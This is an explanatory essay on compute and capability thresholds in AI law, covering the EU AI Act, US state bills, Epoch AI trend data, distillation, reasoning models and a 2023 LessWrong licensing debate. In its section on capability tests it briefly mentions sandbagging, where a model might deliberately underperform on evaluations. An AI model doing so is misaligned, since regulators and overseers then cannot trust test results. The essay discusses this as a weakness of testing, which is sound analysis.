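# Fixed and frontier-relative thresholds in AI regulation, and the regulation of open-weight models

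## What a threshold does in an AI law

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the developers of only some models, so each law needs a rule for which models it covers. That rule is usually a threshold. Lawmakers choose something measurable, set a value, and attach duties such as safety testing or reporting to every model above it. Most AI thresholds so far measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers can write a fixed value into the statute, or they can define the value relative to the most advanced models of the day, so that it changes as those models advance.

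The choice between a fixed and a frontier-relative threshold can decide whether a law applies to a model. Suppose a company trains a language model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. This makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. It is small by the standards of the leading developers, since the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or twenty-five times as much, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures. A fixed compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, covers the company's model. A frontier-relative threshold at one tenth of the largest run is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and excludes it. If the largest run grows fivefold over the next year, the relative threshold rises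 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the fixed threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Either result is defensible. A lawmaker who worries about models that could help someone build a weapon will want the law to cover every model with that ability, whatever its size. One who mainly fears abilities that nobody has seen before will watch the few largest training runs and treat the rest as already understood.

### The parts of a threshold rule

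*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and subjects whoever exceeds that value to more scrutiny. Thresholds are common in other fields. For example, US law treats a bank with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, so the Federal Reserve supervises it more closely.

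The quantity a threshold measures, called its metric, can describe the developer (staff or revenue), the resources used to make the model (compute or money), the model's abilities (test scores) or its reach (number of users). The value at which the threshold is set will be somewhat arbitrary, because risk rises gradually and a threshold is a sharp cutoff. The law will cover models that do not pose the risk it targets if the value is too low (over-inclusion), and miss models that do if it is too high (under-inclusion).

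The timing of the measurement also matters. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, since it has to budget for the chips. Test scores exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a law can hardly demand care with training data from a developer who learns after release that the law applies. A frontier-relative threshold also changes over time, so the statute has to say which date's threshold applies to a model. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the one-tenth line today but would be well below it a year from now if frontier compute grows fivefold.

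The last element is the duty, which can range from notifying a regulator to adopting compulsory safeguards. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that the duty should be lighter and more provisional when the metric is a cruder guide to risk, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. They also recommend that lawmakers decide which risks they want to counter, and which models could pose them, before choosing a number.

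### What training compute counts

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, which people easily confuse with the speed of a computer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled, and a chip's performance to the car's speed. An Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its full rated speed, so about 53,000 of them would need a week to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that computing time for such a run would cost about $7 million, and about $70 million for a run ten times larger. These estimates exclude staff and earlier experiments.

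Most of the operations go into pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a large body of data. Developers then improve the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, typically at less than 1% of the original cost, and anyone who holds a model's weights can do it. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher, and can save a great deal of compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

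There is no agreed standard for which of these operations a law should count. The AI Act counts everything that goes into enhancing a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that so many people fine-tune models so often that measuring every version would be infeasible. Their point about the total is weaker now. Developers have since put far more effort into training that follows pre-training, especially training models to reason, so a count of pre-training alone leaves out more of what makes a model capable. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to an analysis listed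 in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

### From compute to risk

Regulators care about compute only as a stand-in for risk. Heim and Koessler link the two through three loose correlations: more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk.

Loss measures a model's errors in prediction, for instance when it guesses the next word of a text. Scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate loss to training compute. They describe past data and hold for a given model design and training method. A better design reaches the same loss with less compute. A move away from today's kind of neural network could end the relation altogether, though Heim and Koessler expect any such change to be gradual.

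Models with lower loss usually perform better on real tasks, but there are exceptions. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though in some cases further scaling reversed the decline. On other tasks, an ability seems to appear suddenly, partly because the tests give no partial credit. A model's answers to a sum can get steadily closer to the right one but still score zero until they are exactly right.

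In a recent study, compute predicted the upper limit of models' capabilities fairly well. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores attainable on six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. When curves fitted to older models were tested on newer ones, the error stayed below 2% on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics, the highest score attainable with the same compute kept rising over time. An upper limit is less precise than a forecast for an individual model, and many models score below theirs.

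The chain also leaves out what happens after training. Running a trained model is called inference, and a user can put more compute into it by having the model reason at length or by generating many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses such techniques, though these numbers are illustrative. The paper also surveys existing training-compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

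How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on the world as much as on the model. The risk depends on how many malicious people are able and willing to use the model, how well institutions can absorb attacks and accidents, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In cybersecurity, that last question is unsettled.

The researcher Sara Hooker concludes from weaknesses like these that hard-coded compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a judgment that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes with some sympathy. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy but dispute her conclusion, because they think it depends on what the threshold is for.

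### Compute first, capability tests second

They propose using the compute threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Developers of models above the threshold must notify the government and run tests. They may also have to take a few precautions, such as securing the weights, which they can drop if the tests show them to be unnecessary. The test results then determine which safeguards the model needs. US environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

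The case for this order rests on a comparison of the two metrics, which Heim and Koessler offer as a first pass:

| | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable before training | Yes | No |
| Verifiable from outside | High | Medium |
| Hard to game | High | Low to medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium |
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high |

A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. Capability tests need much closer access, and a small change in the wording of a question can shift a score a lot. Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks the ability. A developer may make the model underperform on purpose, or conceivably the model may do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging.

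Compute's high ratings for outside verification and resistance to gaming now look generous. Outside verification requires someone who can monitor the data center, and Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing an AI rule in New York, that a law may fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The claim that compute is hard to game assumes that using less of it produces a worse model. That is true for a fixed training method, but not for distillation, where a developer with access to a stronger model can get comparable abilities with much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the ways to stay below a threshold.

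Capability tests still cannot serve as the first filter, because a developer cannot use them to learn its duties before the model exists. Bommasani and colleagues, whose position is close to Heim and Koessler's, advise against using compute alone. They think that if lawmakers use it at all, it works best as a cheap initial screen. They add that a law should let regulators change both the threshold's value and the metric it uses.

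Capability tests also require a decision about how much capability is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting from a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable to decide cases this way, so the paper recommends using risk limits to help set capability thresholds and basing decisions on those thresholds.

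### Above, at or below the frontier

"Frontier" has two meanings in this debate. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) uses it for the most capable models at a given time. Heim and Koessler use it for the largest training runs so far when they discuss where to set a compute threshold, and they distinguish three possible positions for that threshold.

A threshold above the frontier covers only models larger than any that exist. These models are the most likely to have abilities nobody predicted, and there are few of them to oversee, but a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. A threshold at the frontier also covers the leading models already in use, and lets a government check their developers' assurances. A threshold below the frontier gives a wide margin of safety but covers the most models that don't need regulating. Wherever they set the threshold, regulators might add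 a safety margin of about an order of magnitude, because better post-training methods can improve a model's abilities long after its pre-training is finished.

In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler set three bands: 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP was above the frontier, 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ was at it, and 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ was below it. Grok 4 falls in the highest band. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which was at the frontier when they wrote, is now well below it.

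### Two rates of change

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Most of this growth comes from spending, as training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. The rest comes from chips, whose performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year. This improvement also brings any fixed amount of compute within reach of smaller developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if fivefold growth lasted until 2030, the largest training runs would use roughly 3,000 times more compute than at the time of its publication.

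Meanwhile, algorithmic efficiency is improving, so a given level of performance takes less compute each year. The pace of this trend is much less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from no reduction to fiftyfold. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The highest estimate, about sixtyfold, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute and weights the levels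 subjectively.

The estimates vary so widely because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend on them. The gains also seem to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a total gain of only about eightfold over an older network design in very small models. It found far larger gains in big models, mostly from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of what people credit to algorithms. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates a gain of two to five times a year from this single comparison.

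Researchers sometimes multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference date and call the product effective compute. It tracks capability more closely than raw compute does, but Heim and Koessler advise against using it in law for now because there is no standard way to measure it and outsiders lack the access they would need to measure it.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years. If it falls tenfold each year, the same ability would take 10²². Over the same three years, fivefold annual growth in the largest training runs would raise a frontier-relative threshold 125-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold has to come down once a developer can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. Heim and Koessler see a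 dilemma there, because lowering the threshold while compute is getting cheaper brings startups and university laboratories under rules that lawmakers wrote for the largest companies.

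## Fixed compute thresholds and how their coverage changes over time

Current laws set fixed compute thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in the United States and 10²⁵ in the European Union. The American threshold dates from October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the federal government of any current or planned training run above it. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Models trained on DNA or RNA data had a lower threshold of 10²³. At the time, no model on the market had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since adopted its 10²⁶ threshold.

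California's SB 53 (2025), New York's RAISE Act (2025) and Illinois's SB 315 (2026) all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois law is the strictest. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report before deploying it. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as unauthorized access to the weights, within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. A draft bill in the U.S. House uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. A recent Trump executive order sets up a voluntary regime with no compute threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency chooses which models it covers.

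Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for any of these definitions.

### The European presumption

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm. The provider can contest this presumption. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

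A provider above the EU threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to Maldonado, the test is whether the provider can show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. This makes the rule less rigid than a fixed threshold alone. A model that led the field in 2023 would now be far behind the best models, so its provider would have a much stronger case today, even though the threshold has not changed.

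However, the provider still bears the burden of proof, and the regulator has to consider each case. That is manageable for a few exceptions, but it would be much harder if most models above the threshold were ordinary.

### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it cannot confidently place below that level. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true number in late 2026 is higher. At least four of the 33 are open-weight: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2.

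Far fewer models are known to exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that three do, all released as closed models: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶). The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and its likely range extends below the threshold. In July 2026, the summary on Mondaq still described only a handful of models as above the threshold.

Nobody outside the companies can give an exact number, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI often estimates it from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its 2026 table of model capabilities has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The state laws were written for models like these, but the public cannot tell which of them the laws cover.

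The leading open-weight models of the past year are better documented, and those with estimates are just below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 4.9 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, which is only 3% below the threshold. It is impossible to tell from an outside estimate which side that model is on, especially since the AI Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. More open-weight models may well pass 10²⁵ soon, as they are still growing. *Kimi K3* announces one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

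### More models above the threshold

The growing number of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP suggests how the coverage of higher fixed thresholds could change. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two such models in 2017, five in 2020, 32 in 2022 and 127 in 2024, plus another 94 that had probably passed that level. A law that had fixed its threshold at 10²³ FLOP in 2017 to catch two exceptional models would have covered at least 324 by May 2025. Only 156 of those met Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model, such as wide use, many citations or a record score.

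Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. It first estimates the compute of each future year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute of that year's other models will be distributed relative to the largest as it was from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed the threshold. If past trends continue, about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

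A conservative scenario, in which investment soon levels off and only about three models a year come close to the largest run, gives about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. An aggressive scenario gives 80 and 528. Even in the conservative scenario, where the largest developers nearly stop scaling, the number rises sixfold in three years because other developers catch up. The totals leave out models that are not notable and count all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a law that treats each version separately would cover more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

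Falling prices also let smaller developers train models above a fixed threshold. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the 10²⁵ FLOP training run that Heim and Koessler priced at about $7 million in 2024 will cost about $640,000 in 2030. A 10²⁶ FLOP run will cost about $6.4 million, which many startups could afford.

### Capable models below the threshold

As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold starts to cover weaker models. Better algorithms also let developers train stronger models without reaching the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

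In 2023, users of the forum LessWrong debated which AI models should need a license, after the Center for AI Policy, then a new advocacy group in Washington, proposed that the government license frontier AI development. One user supposed that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods of the day, and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year. After ten years, efficiency would have improved by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. A developer could then get the same performance from 10²⁴ FLOP, and a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would not cover the model.

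More generally, if efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls a thousandfold in log(1,000) / log(*g*) years. Annual doubling now looks like a cautious assumption. At 2.7-fold a year, the rate estimated from language models up to 2023, the thousandfold drop takes seven years, and at tenfold a year it takes three. The example assumes that small training runs benefit as much as large ones. Some research suggests that small runs benefit much less, in which case a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would take longer to catch up.

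Current models already show the effect. The table below compares training compute with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For scale, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points.

| Model | Weights | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
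| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 150 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute, yet only GPT-4 is above the European threshold. The other four models' scores are too close to distinguish on the index, but the models fall into three different legal positions. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but only a large error would change this pattern, since Grok 4's figure is more than fifty times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

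The policy writer Dean Ball predicted much of this in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). Ball argues that banking laws can set thresholds by size because banks generally want to grow, but compute is a cost, so AI developers want to reach the same result with less of it. Startups, universities and Chinese companies cut off from the best chips have the strongest reasons to economize, and the two open-weight models in the table come from Chinese companies. Ball adds that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute. That effect is probably small, since the savings are worth having without any law, and it would matter most to a developer whose next model is close to the threshold.

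### Raising or lowering the threshold

A regulator therefore has reason to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability, but also to raise it to spare small developers. Heim and Koessler add that a higher threshold can be justified if regulators learn from experience that models of a certain size pose little risk, or if society becomes better at coping with attacks.

Ball thinks neither a rising threshold nor a fixed one works. If the threshold rises with the frontier, it applies only to the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities without any duties. If it stays at 10²⁶, much of the industry eventually comes under government oversight, at great cost and, in Ball's view in 2024, without evidence of harm to justify it. Ball would keep reporting duties at most, and otherwise rely on existing law and voluntary technical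 standards.

The best-developed reply, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, accepts a rising threshold and explains why it is useful. Some abilities, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, may not exist in any model yet. They will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so a government should have those models tested. If the testers find nothing dangerous, the government can raise the threshold and test the next generation.

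The article doesn't say what to do once a test finds a dangerous ability, but its reasoning suggests that the threshold should then stop rising and start to fall. The regulator would know roughly how much compute the ability takes, and that amount falls every year. Once some dangerous abilities have appeared and others have not, a single threshold cannot serve for both, because looking for new abilities requires a rising threshold and containing existing ones requires a falling one.

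### A threshold that halves every year

The LessWrong user who gave the worked example also suggested setting the threshold in FLOP or dollars and lowering it at a conservative rate, for instance by half each year. Developers would then know the threshold years ahead, and no agency would have to decide each change.

The rate is hard to choose, however. Suppose the threshold starts at *T* and halves each year, while efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a model at the threshold performs like one trained with *T* × (*g*/2)ᵗ using the original methods. If *g* = 2, the two changes cancel out and the threshold stays at the same capability. If *g* = 2.7, a model at the threshold has 4.5 times as much effective compute after five years, and if *g* = 10, about 3,000 times as much. Halving is too slow under most current estimates of efficiency gains, and a faster cut would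 make the other problem worse.

The other problem is that training runs at the threshold would become cheap. Suppose a law had started at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, when a run of that size cost about $70 million. By 2029 the threshold would fall to about 3 × 10²⁴, and if chips kept improving at the present rate, a run at that level would cost about $300,000. By 2034 the threshold would be about 10²³ and a run would cost around $1,300, so any licensing or audit requirements in the law would apply to student projects.

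The user who made the suggestion said openly that any safe threshold would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years. Another participant warned that a licensing agency with thousands of applications would either become an intrusive nuisance or approve everything without review. The Center for AI Policy replied that it would exempt existing open-source models and offer a fast track for models that were clearly harmless. It also planned a lower tier with only reporting duties. With these measures, a falling threshold could work for a few years. Over a decade, however, almost every case would come to depend on the exemptions rather than the threshold.

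### Reasoning models and inference

A more radical criticism is that training compute no longer measures what matters, wherever the threshold is set. The main evidence comes from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

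Small reasoning models can now match models from very large training runs. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, scores 147 on the capabilities index, the same as Grok 4. Epoch AI believes o4-mini was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its small size. Epoch AI has stopped inferring the compute of reasoning models from their test scores, because scores may relate to compute differently in these models than in earlier ones.

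Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had found, which may partly explain Grok 4's training compute. Those competitors use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training method before starting a long run. A count of the operations used to train one model excludes these experiments.

GPT-5 is a difficult case for the defense of thresholds as a first filter. In 2024, *Transformer* proposed, as an example, a threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to use. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in US law fitted that description. But GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a filter set at 10²⁶ would have missed the model it was meant to select.

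Transformer's article had anticipated some of the difficulty and suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. This is feasible because the training ends before release, so the developer can add up the compute used. The AI Act's definition is already broad enough to include it. But even with this compute counted, two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability if a small amount of later training can improve a model as much as a much larger pre-training run.

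Counting inference, the article's other suggestion, is much harder. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, *Beyond Training* lists four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model, or use more compute when running it. Only the last needs no extra training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that any measure of performance should include inference, because developers can trade training compute for inference compute and vice versa. But inference has no fixed total that a developer could report before release. One user may run a model for a second and another for a day, and people who download an open-weight model run it on their own machines, where its developer cannot see or limit how much compute they use. *Beyond Training* therefore keeps training thresholds as a first screen and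 looks for separate rules on how models are used.

Training compute is now a poor way to rank individual models, especially models from different years, but the evidence doesn't show that compute thresholds are obsolete. Zhang and colleagues could still predict fairly accurately the best scores attainable with a given amount of pre-training. New capabilities also still tend to appear first in closed models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. A threshold that covered the leading closed models would therefore give regulators about four months' warning before an open-weight model caught up. It is unknown whether the 10²⁶ threshold covers those closed models, because their training compute is secret.

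Critics who want to drop thresholds also need a replacement. An article in Transformer points out that without a first filter, developers would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which many startups, unlike large companies, cannot afford. As a fallback, the article suggests a clause like one in versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, that would also require tests of any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold.

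### Distillation

Distillation causes a different kind of gap, because much of the compute behind a distilled model went into training its teacher. The AI Act's recital on cumulative compute mentions synthetic data generation, so the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs should count towards the student's total. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher, which can be far greater.

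New York tried to close this gap by explicitly covering distilled models in the original RAISE Act, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced the provision with California's language. A company that distills its own frontier model still has duties as a frontier developer because it trained the original model. However capable the distilled model is, the compute test imposes no duties on a company that distilled it from someone else's model and has never itself trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

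## Fixed capability thresholds and the small open models they cover

A fixed capability threshold covers every model that reaches a stated level of performance, however much compute went into training it. This avoids the main weakness of a fixed compute threshold, which is that a developer with better algorithms can build an equally capable model while staying below the threshold. But better algorithms also lower the cost of reaching the stated performance level, so smaller developers eventually reach it, and many of them publish their weights. People disagree about whether a law should cover those models, and they debated the question in unusual detail on LessWrong in August 2023, in a discussion of the Center for AI Policy's licensing plan.

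### Four tests for a license

The Center wanted a new federal agency to grant the licenses and monitor AI hardware. A model counted as frontier AI if it met any one of these tests:

- a score of 70% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge
- about 80 billion parameters
- $10 million in training costs
- a trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one)

Meeting any one test was enough for a model to be covered, so the easiest test to meet determined how many models the proposed law would cover. The token test alone made it hard to believe the Center for AI Policy's claim that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. One commenter objected that the test would affect nearly every language model of the previous six months, and listed Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder, all of which had at least a trillion tokens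 of training data. Only the smaller versions of the first Llama fell outside it. The listed models were modest by the standards of the day. Epoch AI estimates that MPT-30B took 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Falcon-40B 2.4 × 10²³, each about one hundredth of GPT-4's training compute.

The knowledge test came close to covering the same models. Llama 2, then the best open-weight model, scored 68.9% on MMLU. A commenter called Bleys pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions already scored above 70% and called them "laughably far from threats". Another commenter searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found 3,276 results, all of which they believed would have to go through government review. That assumes a fine-tuned copy inherits its parent's training tokens, but the search does give a sense of how many people the rule might affect. Llama 2's most popular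 version alone had more than 500,000 downloads.

The parameter test was also flawed, because sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, can be very large without being very capable. Commenters noted that academics had built many models with more than 80 billion parameters that performed far worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

### Larsen's replies

Thomas Larsen, the Center's executive director, answered that critics were confusing the legal power to block models with a ban on them. The definition covered the models an agency could reject, he said, and the agency would approve most of them. The definition had to be broad because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. The fast track for harmless models was meant to offset that breadth, and the exemption for existing open-source models reflected his view that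 nobody could recall them.

A user called 1a3orn asked which pros and cons had led to the 70% threshold. Larsen replied that it was set just above Llama 2, because regulating weaker models seemed unimportant when anyone could use Llama 2 instead, while someone might plausibly turn a stronger model into something dangerous. Larsen also acknowledged that models at the time probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, and that the threshold might have to rise before any bill passed.

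These replies address some of the criticism. An exemption for existing models would cover most of the 3,276 Llama 2 derivatives, but not a new model that someone fine-tunes the following year, when the best open-weight model will be better and more of its derivatives will be above the threshold. Open models will also soon cross any threshold set just above the best of them. If Bleys was right about the fine-tuned versions, some had already crossed this one before the Center published it.

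During the discussion, Larsen of the Center for AI Policy dropped the token test and promised the lower, reporting-only tier. The Center also reworded its claim about who would be affected, naming "only a few technical labs" and the people working with their models. Critics replied that the number of people working with those models was enormous. About 2,000 of the 15,000 AI preprints posted that year on the main preprint server appeared to concern language models.

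A month later, *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (Larsen, 2023) proposed a changeable definition built from several imperfect proxies, including compute, parameter count, spending and predicted capability, instead of seeking a perfect criterion. An agency would be free to alter its scope. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman suspected that people who seemed to disagree about the policy really disagreed about how good the regulator would be, since a broad definition does little harm if the agency approves safe models quickly. Tom McGrath replied that distrust of the regulator was a large part of the objection, and he expected the regulator to overrepresent either the effective altruism community or the big technology companies.

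That diagnosis fits most of the dispute and helps explain the Center's later proposal. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) kept permits but based them on independent private audits. It also exempted every developer that spends less than $1 billion on training, a hundred times the 2023 figure. With that exemption, the law requires much less trust in the agency, because small developers never have to deal with it.

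### Why the token test failed

Three of the four tests measured inputs to a model, and only MMLU measured its performance. The distinction matters because the inputs change in different directions over time.

The Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 set of formulas for spending training compute efficiently, give a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, or a trillion tokens for a model with 50 billion parameters. By that standard, a trillion tokens may have looked like a lot in 2023. But developers who want a model to be cheap to run make it smaller and train it on more tokens. One commenter predicted that open-source developers would do this as much as possible, so most of their models would pass a trillion tokens.

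The prediction was right. A 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models use 20 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla laws suggest. At 400 tokens per parameter, a model with only 2.5 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), this takes about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

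The spending test shifts in the opposite direction. As chips improve, $10 million buys more compute every year, so a model has to be larger to reach the threshold. Bleys thought this test the most sensible of the four and would have kept only it, lowering the amount each year to offset falling costs. Bleys also suggested setting limits as a percentage of the best model's performance.

### The argument premise by premise

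The critics' complaint about MMLU is the one that applies to fixed capability thresholds in general. Put as an argument, it runs like this:

1. The law covers every model that reaches a fixed level of capability.
2. The compute and money needed to reach any fixed level fall every year.
3. So small developers will come to train models above the line, and many will publish the weights.
4. These small models are harmless.
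5. So the law will come to cover mostly harmless models, and a fixed level is the wrong rule.

Falling costs are well documented, so small developers will cross the threshold. The weak point in the argument is the claim that their models will be harmless. The critics based this claim on the models of 2023, and Larsen agreed that those were harmless. But the argument holds only if every later model that crosses the threshold is also harmless, and that depends on what the threshold marks.

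Suppose the threshold is the ability to guide someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. A large closed model reaches it first, and a student's model reaches it three years later. The student's model can give the same help to the same people. Its small size doesn't reduce the risk and may even increase it, since a small model runs on hardware that many people own. A law aimed at this risk ought to cover it. Now suppose the threshold is a score of 70% on a test of history, law and school mathematics. A model that reaches it has shown broad knowledge, which is only loosely connected with the ability to cause harm. The critics are right that, under this threshold, each year's improvement in algorithms brings more models under the law for no good reason.

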